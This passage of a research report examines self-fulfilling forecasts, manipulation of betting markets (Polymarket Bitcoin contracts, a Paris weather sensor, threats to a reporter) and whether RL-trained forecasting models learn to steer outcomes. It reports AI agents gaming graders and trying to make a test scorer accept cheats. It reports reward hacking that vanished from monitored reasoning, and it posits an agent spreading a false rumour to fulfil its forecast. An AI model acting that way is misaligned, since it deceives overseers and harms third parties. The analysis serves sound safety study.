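A predictor can also arrive at self-fulfilling forecasts without modelling its effects on events. *Predictors as Agents* argues that a sufficiently powerful predictor, trained on a stream of events that its own predictions influence, will learn about that influence and has to report a fixed point to be accurate. But in the discussion of Maxwell's post, Vanessa Kosoy gave an example in which the predictor knows nothing about its influence.

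In each round, the predictor outputs "A" or "B". If it outputs "A", A happens 99% of the time. If it outputs "B", B always happens. The predictor treats A as having a fixed chance of happening, estimates that chance from past rounds, and outputs "A" with the estimated probability. Suppose it outputs "A" in half the rounds. A then happens in 49.5% of all rounds, so the estimate falls slightly, the predictor outputs "A" less often, and the estimate falls again. Kosoy showed that the predictor ends up always outputting "B".

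How fast this happens depends on how the predictor learns. If developers keep retraining it on only the latest large batch of rounds, the share of "A" predictions halves after about 69 retrainings. If it instead learns from every past round equally, its history would have to grow roughly 2^100 times as long before the share halved on average, so in practice the share would never halve.

This drift influences events, but it isn't steering, because the predictor doesn't choose the more predictable result. To see this, suppose A still happens 99% of the time after the prediction "A", but B now happens 98% of the time after the prediction "B". A predictor that maximized its accuracy would always predict A. Kosoy's predictor would instead settle at predicting A in two thirds of the rounds, because at that point its predictions match the frequencies it observes.

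Demski described a person who often asks the machine what they are going to do, and tends to do what it predicts if they can see how. The machine learns which predictions the person follows, the person's behaviour becomes more regular, and the machine becomes more confident in those predictions. This happens without either of them setting out to make the person predictable. Demski added that a machine that could predict this process might go straight to the end result.

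Maxwell reached similar conclusions in a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*. If people keep asking a predictor the same question and tell it each time what it said before, it may change its answer until it reaches one that stays true, as the company forecasts did under repeated retraining. Two predictors that know nothing about themselves could do the same by reacting to each other's answers.

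A commenter called Bunthut won Maxwell's prize for the best account of what might go wrong, with an argument that also applies to the bank with self-fulfilling forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%. Suppose the predictor has a rough theory that the box on the desk always announces the worst forecast for depositors. Asked about the bank, it works out that the box will announce 90% and that depositors will react by withdrawing their money, so it answers 90%. The forecast turns out to be accurate, which confirms the theory. Scoring on accuracy doesn't favour this theory over one in which the box always announces the best forecast for depositors, so the danger is that a predictor could pick up either by accident and never receive evidence against it.

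### Evidence from language models

Byrnes asked his readers to establish by experiment whether language models do this, and under exactly what conditions. The company example suggests one such experiment. Experimenters could take a model that has learned to forecast only from past events, describe the company and how its lenders react, and tell the model that lenders will read its answer. With the numbers used earlier, a model that ignores its readers will forecast 50%, one that looks for an answer that will still be accurate after publication will forecast about 67%, and one that chooses the answer with the best expected Brier score will forecast 100%. The instructions should ask for a forecast and not for a high score, because a model that is asked to maximise its score and does so may only be following instructions.

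Reports from 2026 describe related behaviour in models that do much more than forecast. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, reported that Google's model had in rare cases tried to game its grading during training. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's platform during a cybersecurity test. It found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that they spent days trying to make the scorer accept cheats.

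These cases settle a point the 2019 debate left open by showing that trained models can work out that something is scoring them, investigate how, and act on what they find. A predictor with the same abilities and access to tools might try to change the record of an outcome, as someone did with the map of Myrnohrad. But the agents were carrying out tasks, and developers commonly train such agents by rewarding the results of their actions. The cases don't show that a model trained only to match settled outcomes would choose forecasts for their effects, and they give no estimate of how often a forecasting system would do so. They are most relevant to a predictor that developers build by adapting a model already trained by rewarding the results of its actions.

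It may also be hard to catch steering by reading what a model writes while it works. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety report on a small training run that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Signs of reward hacking (getting a good grade by a shortcut instead of doing the task) rose by 26% in the model's solutions, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. A developer who penalised a predictor for writing about the lenders' reactions might likewise teach it to stop mentioning them while it kept forecasting 100%.

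## What do betting markets show about traders who can change outcomes?

In betting markets, people stake their own money on forecasts, and some can affect the events they bet on. On a site such as Polymarket, a contract typically pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a forecast of about 30%.

News reports use the word "manipulation" for several practices. A trader might buy a candidate's contracts to raise their price and make the candidate look popular, or bet on inside knowledge, as people suspected after someone bet successfully on the fall of Venezuela's president. Neither practice has to change the event itself. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) uses the term *outcome manipulation* for directly changing the chance of an event one is betting on. A trader can profit just as much by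 changing the record used to settle the bet.

Most of the reassuring research on manipulation is about attempts to move prices. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) summarises the findings: false prices attract better-informed traders, who profit by correcting them, and the effects of past attempts soon faded. This correction fails when a trader makes the event happen, because anyone who bet against it loses, however well informed they were.

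### How a trader's incentive differs from a forecaster's

A trader profits from the gap between the price paid and the final outcome, so the largest profits come from events that almost nobody expected. A forecaster judged by Brier score gains instead by making an event more certain.

Suppose an event has a 0.5% chance of happening and its contract costs half a cent. A trader who buys $100 worth and then makes the event happen receives $20,000. A lone forecaster who reported 0.5% already expects a nearly perfect score, and preventing the event would add only about 0.005 to it. The table compares the trader and the forecaster at several prices, assuming each price equals the event's true chance.

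| Price | Trader's profit per $1 spent, if the trader makes the event happen | Forecaster's gain in expected Brier score from making the outcome certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cents | $199 | 0.005 |
| 10 cents | $9 | 0.09 |
| 50 cents | $1 | 0.25 |
| 90 cents | $0.11 | 0.09 |

A trader who can change outcomes profits more from causing an event the less likely it seems, and can just as easily bet against an event that seems nearly certain. The trader can also stake as much as other people will bet against, whereas a forecaster can gain at most one point on a question.

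A low price doesn't show why an event is unlikely. Unlikely events are often hard to bring about, but some are easy. Contracts on a strong earthquake tomorrow and on a false reading from an unguarded thermometer might both cost half a cent, though a trader could cause only the false reading.

Whether a forecaster gains from causing a surprise doesn't depend on whether the reward is money. In the manager's decision market described earlier, experts earned money for improving on the previous forecast. Under a Brier score, an expert who raised a forecast from 0.5% to 100% and then made the event happen would earn about 0.99 points. Metaculus' Peer score, which compares forecasters with one another, also rewards someone who secretly arranges a surprise. A language model trained on market questions could therefore have different incentives depending on whether its developers reward accuracy or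 trading profit.

### Paying people not to sabotage

Companies have set up internal markets in which employees forecast outcomes such as whether a project will finish on time. An engineer who bets on a delay can profit by causing one. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) looked for payment rules that avoid this problem. They call a rule "principal-aligned" if it gives no participant a reason to act against the interests of the principal, the person paying for the forecasts.

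Adding a large enough bonus for success to the Brier score removes the incentive for sabotage. Under the Brier score alone, an engineer who reports a 10% chance of finishing on time scores −0.81 if the project succeeds and −0.01 if it fails, and so gains 0.8 by sabotaging it. If the company adds one point for success, the engineer scores 0.19 for success and still scores −0.01 for failure. The bonus doesn't depend on the report, so it gives the engineer no reason to lie. With this bonus, an engineer who reports q scores 2q more for success than for failure, so sabotage never raises the score. A bonus of half a point would be too small, because anyone who reported less than 25% would still gain from failure.

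This protection is expensive when many people could do the damage. Shi and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any principal-aligned mechanism with n participants costs the principal on the order of n times as much as one without this protection.

In one kind of market, employees take turns revising a forecast of whether a project will succeed, and each earns the improvement in the forecast's Brier score. The improvements add up to the last forecast's score minus the first's, so the company never pays more than one point in total, however many people take part. But an employee who lowers the forecast from 90% to 10% earns 1.6 points more if the project fails than if it succeeds. To remove any incentive to make the project fail, the company would have to offer each employee up to two points for success, which could cost 200 points with a hundred employees.

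The approach also needs a principal who prefers one outcome. A company wants its project to finish, but a public betting site has no preference about whether Bitcoin rises in the next five minutes. Paying everyone a bonus if Bitcoin rises would only give people a reason to push the price up.

### When everyone can interfere

Ottaviani and Sørensen asked what happens if a company opens a market without any such protection. In their model, employees trade contracts on whether a project will meet its deadline. They start with different opinions, receive private information, and dislike risk. Each can also work to raise or lower the odds of success, though each further change takes more effort than the last. They all know the others can do this too.

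Employees who bet on a project's success work to help it, and those who bet on its failure work to hinder it. Much of this effort cancels out, but usually some effect remains. For two equally risk-averse traders, the remaining effect moves the project's chance of success towards 50%, because the trader betting on success works harder when the price is below 50% and the trader betting on failure works harder when it is above. A lone forecaster scored with the Brier score would instead push the event towards certainty.

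The reason is that the same effort matters more to someone who thinks the outcome is in doubt. Suppose that, after all their efforts, the optimist puts the chance of success at 50% and the pessimist puts it at 10%, which gives a market price of 25%. If the optimist raises the odds by half, a 50% chance becomes 60%, a gain of ten points. If the pessimist lowers the odds by a third, a 10% chance becomes about 7%, a gain of about three points for the pessimist. If the cost of effort grows with its square, then in the model the optimist puts in five units of effort for every three from the pessimist, so the project becomes somewhat more likely to succeed.

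In this model, the price already includes the effect of everyone's interference, so nobody is misled and a manager can read the price as a probability. Ottaviani and Sørensen expect this last result to fail under other assumptions about risk. They also assume that traders ignore their own effect on the price, which they admit may be unrealistic. They leave it to others to measure how much outcome manipulation occurs in real markets.

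Chakraborty and Das, in *Trading On A Rigged Game*, add the possibility that some of the people who decide an outcome don't trade on it. They find two types of equilibrium, depending on how likely those people are to trade. Someone who secretly arranges for a long shot to win differs from Ottaviani and Sørensen's employees because the other traders have set the price without allowing for the interference.

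### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

The most detailed evidence comes from a contract that Polymarket launched on February 12, 2026. An "up" contract pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute period is at least as high as at the start, and a new period opens every five minutes. A trader can buy the "up" contract and then buy enough Bitcoin in the last few seconds to raise the price above its starting level.

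Dai and colleagues studied 16,073 of these contracts from the eight weeks ending April 8. Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so they could track the profits of each *wallet*, an account identified by an address instead of a name. They compared these records with Bitcoin trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange.

The bets were small compared with the market that settled them. In the median five-minute period, traders exchanged about 105,000 contracts, each worth at most $1, while $3.15 million of Bitcoin changed hands on Binance. But a manipulator only has to move the price a little at the end, because in half of the periods Bitcoin moved by less than 0.07% from start to finish.

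After these contracts launched, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of each period was about 50% higher than before. The increase was about 3.9 times as large in the roughly 6% of periods when the bet was still close to even. Within the next ten seconds, the price reversed about a quarter of its late movement in the close bets and a tenth in the others. If real news had caused the late trading, the new price should have lasted.

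To see whether the late trades changed results, Dai and colleagues picked out the 10% of periods with the most lopsided trading in the final ten seconds. In these 1,613 periods, the imbalance at the end was at least 16 times its typical level earlier in the same period. A disproportionate number of them were at weekends or overnight, when the same amount of money moves the price further. The table shows how often the less favoured side won when the late trades backed it, and how often it won in the other periods.

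| Favourite's price ten seconds before the end | Underdog's win rate with a late push behind it | Underdog's win rate in other periods |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 65% | 41% |
| 60–70 cents | 68% | 29% |
| 70–80 cents | 54% | 18% |
| 80–90 cents | 54% | 9% |
| 90 cents or more | 34% | 1% |

The bottom row covers bets where market prices implied that the outcome was almost certain. Bets on the underdog cost less than ten cents and won about a third of the time, so they returned several times their price on average. This fits the idea that traders gain most from surprises.

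The table alone doesn't prove manipulation, because late news would also produce heavy trading and make the favourite lose. Hedging is another possible cause, since a dealer who has sold many "up" contracts loses money if Bitcoin rises and might buy Bitcoin as protection. Dai and colleagues reply that such a dealer has almost nothing to hedge when one side is nearly certain to win. Dealers' exposure also built up gradually during each period, while the buying on Binance came in the last few seconds.

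### Who gained, and how much

Dai and colleagues classed a wallet as a manipulator if it had traded in at least five of the 1,613 suspicious periods and made a total of at least $2,000 in them. Of 243,155 wallets, 821 met this test. Together they made $8.2 million in the suspicious periods and about $90,000 in all other periods. Market makers, who continually offer to buy and sell, lost $0.6 million in the suspicious periods, and everyone else lost $7.6 million.

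I would treat the $8.2 million as a rough estimate. Wallets chosen for their winnings in certain periods will show large winnings in those periods even if some were just lucky, and the lucky ones would also roughly break even in other periods. It would be fairer to choose the wallets using half of the suspicious periods and measure their profits in the other half. The figure also leaves out trading fees and whatever the late trades cost on Binance, whose records don't link those trades to Polymarket wallets. Dai and colleagues note that they observed the traders' profits but not their intentions.

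Ordinary bettors may lose even when nobody manipulates their contract. In the paper's model, Bitcoin dealers can see that someone has bought an "up" contract but not whether the buyer is a manipulator. They therefore treat a late purchase of Bitcoin as less informative and raise the price by less, which makes the contract slightly less likely to pay. A manipulator can offset this by pushing the price up, but an ordinary buyer can't. The dealers' suspicion also limits the manipulator, who does best by entering only some of the time, so that dealers can't be sure who is behind a late purchase.

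### Longer contracts and average prices

Polymarket also runs a fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract, which at the time settled the same way, on the price at a single moment. Before the five-minute version existed, the imbalance on Binance rose by only about 7% in the last ten seconds of these contracts. Dai and colleagues detected no effect on the size of price movements and no reversal afterwards.

In their model, a longer contract should be safer because ordinary trading usually has time to move the price too far from its starting level for one late order to change the result. If 30% of orders come from traders who know which way Bitcoin is heading, the model's formula gives about a 46% chance that one late order could decide the result after two ordinary orders, 15% after ten and 7% after twenty.

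The difference between the two contracts is less clear in the data than in the model. The figures for the fifteen-minute contract come from the four months before the five-minute contract launched, when traders may not yet have learned to manipulate the outcome. After the launch, prices reversed more sharply when both contracts ended at the same moment, which suggests that the fifteen-minute contract may have added to the incentive to manipulate.

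Polymarket began settling these contracts on an average price in August, after Dai and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on June 30 and Bloomberg reported on it in July. From August 14, the five-minute contract settled on the average price over 60 seconds, so pushing the price in the last ten seconds had only a sixth of its former effect.

In the 79 days before the change, the late jump in trading was about 3.3 times as large in close bets as in others. In the 79 days from August 14, there was no detectable difference. Late pushes against a favourite priced at 90 cents or more had succeeded 27% of the time before the change. Afterwards the underdog won 2.5% of such bets, against 2.0% in ordinary periods. (For the later bets, Dai and colleagues measured the favourite's price 60 seconds before the end.)

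Successful pushes fell partly because late trades now count for less, whatever their purpose. The change in behaviour is stronger evidence of manipulation, because people trading Bitcoin on genuine news would have had no reason to stop when a betting site changed its formula. Hedging might also have declined, but it doesn't explain the earlier upsets in bets that were nearly settled. Deliberate manipulation is therefore by far the most likely explanation for much of the late trading.

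Profits for the 921 wallets that met the manipulator test before the change also fell, from $7.4 million in suspicious periods to $8,000 afterwards. Some decline was likely anyway, because Dai and colleagues had chosen these wallets for their earlier winnings. The researchers also checked whether manipulators were spreading their trades over the full 60 seconds and found little sign of it.

### A warm evening at a Paris airport

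In April 2026, Polymarket settled bets on the daily high temperature in Paris using a weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reported that the station's readings unexpectedly jumped by 4°C on the evening of April 6 and by 5°C on the evening of April 15. Each jump produced the station's highest reading of the day.

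Some people had bet on such a result. According to Euronews (2026), one user made almost €30,000 on April 6. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reported that another bet $119 on April 15 and made a $21,398 profit. That trader paid about 0.55 cents on average for each dollar received, close to the half-cent price of the contract in the earlier example.

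The readings and the payouts are well documented. The French weather service, Météo-France, filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering, and told DL News that it had relied on physical findings at one of its instruments as well as sensor data. The data firm Bubblemaps found no similar spike at other stations in the area, and found that the winning bet on April 15 was 20 times the size of the trader's usual bet. The trader later deleted the account.

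This makes tampering likely, but it doesn't establish who did it or how. The popular theory that someone used a hair dryer began as an online rumour, and nobody has publicly shown that the winning bettors went near the sensor. There appear to be no reports of an arrest or charge since. In July the French gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket (Mamudi, 2026, *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity*), but that order doesn't show who, if anyone, heated the sensor.

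If someone did tamper with the sensor, they changed the weather record rather than the weather, much as an unauthorized edit to a war map settled the bet on Myrnohrad. Polymarket responded by switching to a sensor at Le Bourget, another Paris airport. This replaces the suspect sensor, but the bets still depend on a single sensor.

### Threats to a reporter

Bettors can also pressure the people who report what happened. On March 10, 2026, Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, reported that an Iranian missile had landed in an open area near the town of Beit Shemesh. Polymarket users had bet on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and his report could affect how the bet settled.

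*Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (Fabian, 2026) describes death threats the reporter received from people who wanted a story changed. Changing it could have helped those who had bet against a strike. At least one person offered a share of the profits, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fabian considered revising the story, then stood by it and went to the police.

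CTech's *I knew I had reported accurately and would not change it* put the bet at $23 million, though reports of its size differ. Polymarket said it had blocked the accounts of the users who made the threats and would pass their details to the authorities. Its statement supports Fabian's account that bettors made the threats, but it doesn't publicly identify them or show how much each stood to win. There appear to be no reports of later charges here either.

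The attempt failed because one reporter, Fabian, resisted it. He hadn't agreed to settle anyone's bet, but when a market relies on a news report, strangers have a reason to bribe or threaten the person who wrote it.

### Rules and safeguards

US law gives exchanges the main responsibility for preventing manipulation. An exchange registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and similar contracts, may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The commission's staff reaffirmed this for event contracts in a 2026 advisory. In June the commission proposed new rules for contracts that may be against the public interest, in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Issues Prediction Market Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Public Interest Determinations* (2026) explains that exchanges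 would still have to meet the manipulation standard.

The standard didn't apply to the Paris bets because they were placed on Polymarket's overseas exchange, which US regulators don't supervise. Where it does apply, an exchange has to judge in advance who could change an outcome, what it would cost them and how much they could win. Dai and colleagues argue that short contracts on asset prices raise the concern the standard is meant to address.

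Limits on bet size reduce what a manipulator can win. Suppose the underdog's contracts cost five cents each, and a push that costs $1,000 in losses on Binance raises its chance from 1% to 34%. Each contract then gains the manipulator about 29 cents on average, so the push is profitable only with at least about 3,450 contracts. A limit of 3,000 would remove the profit, unless the manipulator used two wallets. Dai and colleagues suggest such limits but didn't test them, and they couldn't tell when several wallets belonged to one person.

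Limits help much less when interference is cheap. If tampering with a thermometer cost $50 and carried no risk of punishment, a trader paying 0.55 cents a contract could cover that cost by staking 28 cents. Any limit should therefore apply to possible winnings rather than the stake, and even then it would have to be very low to protect an unguarded sensor.

Averaging over a longer settlement window has the best evidence behind it, which comes from Polymarket's rule change. It works when the manipulator can influence the price or reading only briefly. The Paris bets depended on the day's highest reading, so one false spike was enough to change the result. A 4°C error lasting half an hour would have raised the day's average by less than 0.1°C. But averaging would change the bet from the daily high to the daily average, and it can't help with a yes-or-no event such as a missile strike.

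Using several sources helps if a manipulator would have to corrupt each one separately. The middle reading from three distant weather stations, for example, wouldn't have moved when one of them jumped. Combining sources helps less with Bitcoin prices, because traders who profit from price differences between exchanges quickly bring those prices back together. Even before August, Polymarket used a price that combined data from many exchanges, but enough buying or selling on Binance could have moved that price too.

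Better records can't protect a market from someone who changes the event itself. If an engineer bets on a delay and then causes it, the delay is real, and every honest source will report it. The engineer's company could bar the engineer from trading, or pay more for success than the bet would, but it would first have to know which employees could cause the delay.

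## Do language models trained to forecast real events have this incentive?

AI developers now train language models to forecast using thousands of dated questions with recorded answers from betting sites. The training combines reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule, the same combination that would lead the company-failure system to exaggerate. But in most known cases the events were over before training began, so no forecast could affect the outcome it was scored on. One system, from April 2026, was trained on events that were still undecided.

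### How the training works

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical procedure. The developers collect dated news articles and choose a cutoff date. They use only articles from before the cutoff to generate yes-or-no questions about events due to be settled after it. A separate language model then reads later articles to determine the outcomes, and the developers discard any question it can't settle with confidence.

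During training, the model sees the question and the earlier articles, writes its reasoning, and then gives a probability. The developers choose events from after the period covered by the model's original training data, because otherwise the model might remember the answer.

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question several times and reach different forecasts. Turtel and colleagues sample four answers, give each a logarithmic score, and subtract the group's average from each score. The update then makes the above-average answers more likely. This method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO.

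Suppose the four forecasts are 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, and the event happens. Their scores relative to the group average are about −0.25, −0.06, +0.09 and +0.22. Training reinforces the 80% answer most, even if 60% was the best forecast anyone could have made from those articles. This kind of luck averages out only over many questions.

### Systems trained on settled events

Turtel and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions with cutoffs between July 2024 and January 2025. On 293 later questions from Metaculus, its average Brier score rose from −0.247 to −0.179. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored −0.211.

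Turtel and colleagues had settled every training question before training started, so the forecasts can't have changed the events. The model that judged the outcomes was never given the forecasts, so they couldn't influence the recorded answers either. Turtel and colleagues also didn't use test results to choose between versions of the model, which rules out the kind of selection that can reward steering events even when every training event is in the past.

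Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes similar training by Mantic, a forecasting company. Mantic trained the model on about 10,000 questions whose answers the company already knew, and used the Brier score as the model's reward. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8 on Metaculus' Baseline scale, where answering 50% to everything scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100.

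In both projects, the developers gathered the evidence in advance. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to search for its own evidence. They used 2,113 settled Polymarket questions and let the model search the web, read pages and look up financial data, with filters to remove anything from after the cutoff. The reward was 1 − (q − y)² for a forecast and 0.55 for no answer. A forecast of 50% always earns 0.75, so the model could never gain by refusing to answer.

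On 265 later questions, the trained model averaged −0.254, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at −0.256. Both did slightly worse than answering 50% every time, which would have scored −0.25. Afifi and colleagues had picked questions that had no clear favorite in the market, and they hid the market price, which scored about −0.189. The training had a clearer effect on calibration. The average gap between the model's stated probabilities and how often the events happened fell from 0.185 to 0.128.

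Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, had a model research and forecast each event on several dates before it was settled. They trained on 1,028 past Polymarket events, which gave 3,965 combinations of event and date. The model's average score on later events rose from −0.731 to −0.626. (These figures look worse than the others partly because this version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors for every possible answer.)

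Ye and colleagues also proved that their training objective is proper. Let p be an event's probability given all the news available on the forecast date, h its probability given only what the model found, and q the model's report. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, the expected shortfall from a perfect forecaster is the average of

(p − h)² + (h − q)².

The first term measures how much the model lost by missing relevant evidence, and the second measures how much it lost by misreporting what it found. Neither can be negative, so the model does best by finding the evidence and then reporting honestly.

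The proof assumes that the reported forecast doesn't affect the event's probability. It therefore supports honest forecasting in Ye and colleagues' training, which used events that were already settled, but it doesn't cover published forecasts of events that are still open.

### Leaked answers

A model trained on past events can also score well because the outcome has leaked into the text it is given and influenced its forecast. Leaks and steering can both produce suspiciously good forecasts, but with steering, the forecast influences the outcome.

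Leaks are common. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) used 393 settled questions to test Google's date filter, which is meant to return only pages from before a chosen date. For 41% of the questions, at least one page revealed the answer. The figure for DuckDuckGo was 55%. A leak can occur when an old article contains a later update or appears beside links to newer stories. A forecaster's average Brier score was −0.10 when it read pages with strong leaks and −0.24 when it read pages without any leaks.

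Developers use several defences against leaks. Afifi and colleagues blocked betting sites, removed text dated after the cutoff, and had another language model check each remaining result. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) describes a more cautious approach, in which the model receives no articles from the last month before a question is settled. Filtering can still miss leaks. *OracleProto* (2026) reports them in 1.37% of 10,000 search results that had passed its filter. If leaks were spread evenly, a model that read twenty such results would have about a 24% chance of seeing at least one.

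Training on data that leaks outcomes rewards a model for finding answers that won't exist when it has to make a real forecast, not for steering events. Steering can't explain surprisingly good forecasts of events that were over before the model answered, and a leaked outcome can't explain them for events that were still open.

### Systems trained on open events

Developers can avoid leaked outcomes by asking about events that haven't happened yet, but a forecast may then be able to influence its own score. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that trains a model on such events. Every evening it collected 500 questions due to be settled the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be 84–85°F. The model searched the web and made four forecasts for each question. The following evening, the system looked up the outcomes, calculated Brier rewards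 and updated the model.

About 36% of the questions had no retrievable answer by then, and the system discarded them, so a forecast gained nothing when its outcome was missing. Han and colleagues trained three small models this way, and after eight days the models were generally more accurate and better calibrated.

The forecasts had almost no way to affect the events. The system stored them overnight, and the model's only tool was a web search, which can't change the temperature in Dallas. In practice, this was much closer to a sealed forecast than to live scoring. But if the developers published the forecasts each evening, the setup would become live scoring, even with the same training code.

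Two other projects used open questions but left the outcomes out of the reward. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, rewarded a model for matching the current Polymarket price on 512 questions, so causing an event would have earned the model nothing. Levy preferred prices because a single outcome is a noisy measure of a forecast's quality. For example, someone who gives a die a one-in-six chance of landing on six is right, but looks badly wrong whenever a six comes up. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the choice between outcomes and prices as one between variance and bias.

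Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, rewarded the quality of the research instead. They had found that forecasts based on flawed reasoning were right about as often as the others. The model regularly condenses its findings into notes, and a second model grades each stage of the work using a rubric, a fixed list of criteria covering the searches, evidence, inferences, probabilities and notes. A stage with a serious fault, such as an invented fact, scores −1.

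The 680 questions used for this reinforcement learning stayed open until training had finished, so their outcomes had no effect on the reward. With the new note-taking method and preliminary training on examples, the model's average Brier score on 126 later Polymarket questions rose from −0.221 to −0.147, compared with −0.134 for market prices. This training doesn't reward influencing events, but it may reward influencing the grader, since reasoning that merely looks careful could get a good grade.

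### Why comparing forecasts removes most of the reward

The earlier analysis of policy-gradient training suggests that a system like FutureWorld would learn to exaggerate if its developers published its forecasts. But in that analysis each forecast had its own outcome. GRPO scores a whole group of forecasts against the same outcome, which removes most of the credit a forecast would get for moving it. This argument about GRPO is this report's own.

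The company's risk of failure is 0.4 + 0.4q after a forecast of q. Here the model makes eight forecasts, and lenders react to their average. Seven are honest forecasts of 67%, and one is exaggerated to 100%. The average is 71%, which raises the true risk from 66.7% to 68.3%. The table compares the expected Brier scores in this setup with those when each forecast goes to a different company's lenders.

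| Setup | Score for 67% | Score for 100% |
|---|---|---|
| All eight forecasts share one company | −0.217 | −0.317 |
| Each forecast has its own company | −0.222 | −0.200 |

When the forecasts share a company, the exaggerated forecast makes failure slightly more certain, which raises the honest forecasts' scores from −0.222 to −0.217. The exaggerated forecast also gains from this, but it loses far more by being inaccurate. It scores below the group average, so training makes it less likely.

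More generally, if an event's probability rises by a small amount d, the expected Brier score of a report q rises by (2q − 1)d. The group's average score rises by (2m − 1)d, where m is the average report. Relative to the group, the report's score therefore changes by only

2(q − m)d.

The benefit that all the forecasts share has dropped out. What remains is small if the forecasts are close together.

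In the company example, suppose the model's forecasts are spread symmetrically around μ. With K forecasts in a group, the average push on μ is

(1 − 1/K) × 2(f(μ) − μ).

This is the outcome-given update described earlier, slightly scaled down and with no steering term, so training converges to the honest forecast of 67%. The result is the same if the developers publish a randomly chosen forecast instead of the average.

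Ye and colleagues proved that subtracting the group average doesn't change the direction of the expected update, but their proof assumes that the forecasts don't affect the shared outcome. If they do, subtracting the average removes the steering term, which changes the direction.

The credit doesn't cancel if each forecast has its own outcome, as in the second row of the table. It wouldn't cancel if the developers scored each forecast in a separate simulation of the lenders, either. The credit also doesn't cancel if they compare each score with a running average over other questions or with a second network's prediction, as some other reinforcement learning methods do. Neither the average nor the prediction goes up when a forecast makes this particular event more certain.

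Another exception arises when a model can act as well as forecast. For example, eight runs of a model that can send email might each forecast whether a company will fail. Seven report a 30% risk. The eighth emails suppliers a rumour that the company is insolvent and reports 95%. All eight are scored on the same outcome, but only the eighth forecast accounts for the email. If the company fails, the eighth run scores −0.0025 and the others score −0.49, which puts it about 0.43 above the group average. Training would strongly reinforce both the email and the forecast.

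Some versions of GRPO also divide each result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This can cause exaggeration even when steering is impossible. Suppose a company has a two-thirds chance of failing whatever anyone forecasts, and the model's forecasts are all close to 67%. The higher forecasts score better if the company fails, and the lower ones score better if it survives. Without the division, each survival pushes the forecasts down twice as hard as each failure pushes them up, and the pushes balance because failures are twice as common. The division makes both pushes the same size, so the more frequent failures move the forecasts up towards 100%.

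In experiments on settled events, Ye and colleagues found that the division made forecasts too extreme. Ye and colleagues, Mantic, and Turtel and colleagues all leave it out. A model trained with the division could still do harm after release, even though nothing in training had rewarded it for influencing events. If lenders reacted to its report of 100%, the company's risk would rise.

### What would create the incentive

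Machine forecasts are now good enough for people to act on. In Metaculus' summer 2026 comparison, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within the range of chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

Some of these forecasts are already public. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists forecasts and the reasons given for them by the systems of Mantic and two other companies. Lightning Rod, the company behind *Future-as-Label*, has published a forecast by a later model. But no known forecasting system learns from how its published forecasts turned out. Turtel and colleagues wrote that they were exploring feedback from models in use, so this could change.

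Giving forecasting models tools to act would be a bigger change, because it would create the exception in which group comparison doesn't help. The models described above can search, read and in some cases run calculations, but their developers didn't give them tools to send messages or place trades.

Rewarding a language model for trading profit would make surprising outcomes especially valuable to it, as they are to human traders. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) studies reinforcement learning for language models that trade in a simulated market. A trader who orders a quantity Q at price P earns (V − P) × Q, where V is the asset's eventual value. The simulation draws V at random each period, so an order can move the price but not V. On a real betting site, a trader might be able to change V. Comparing traders within a group would offer little protection against this, because whoever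 placed the largest bet on the changed outcome would gain the most.

Developers might also choose between models by their live results. They already have the data to do this, because Metaculus' *FutureEval* runs major AI models on open questions and ranks them as the questions are settled. But as with the two versions of the company-failure system, this comparison favours steering mainly when each model's forecasts affect different events, and the models on FutureEval answer many of the same questions.

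## Can a predictor be trained to have no stake in outcomes?

The forecasting models described above have little incentive to steer events, but a different product decision could change that. In June 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a predictor whose training rules would exclude this incentive. The predictor is the core of Scientist AI, a design under development at LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific work Bengio leads.

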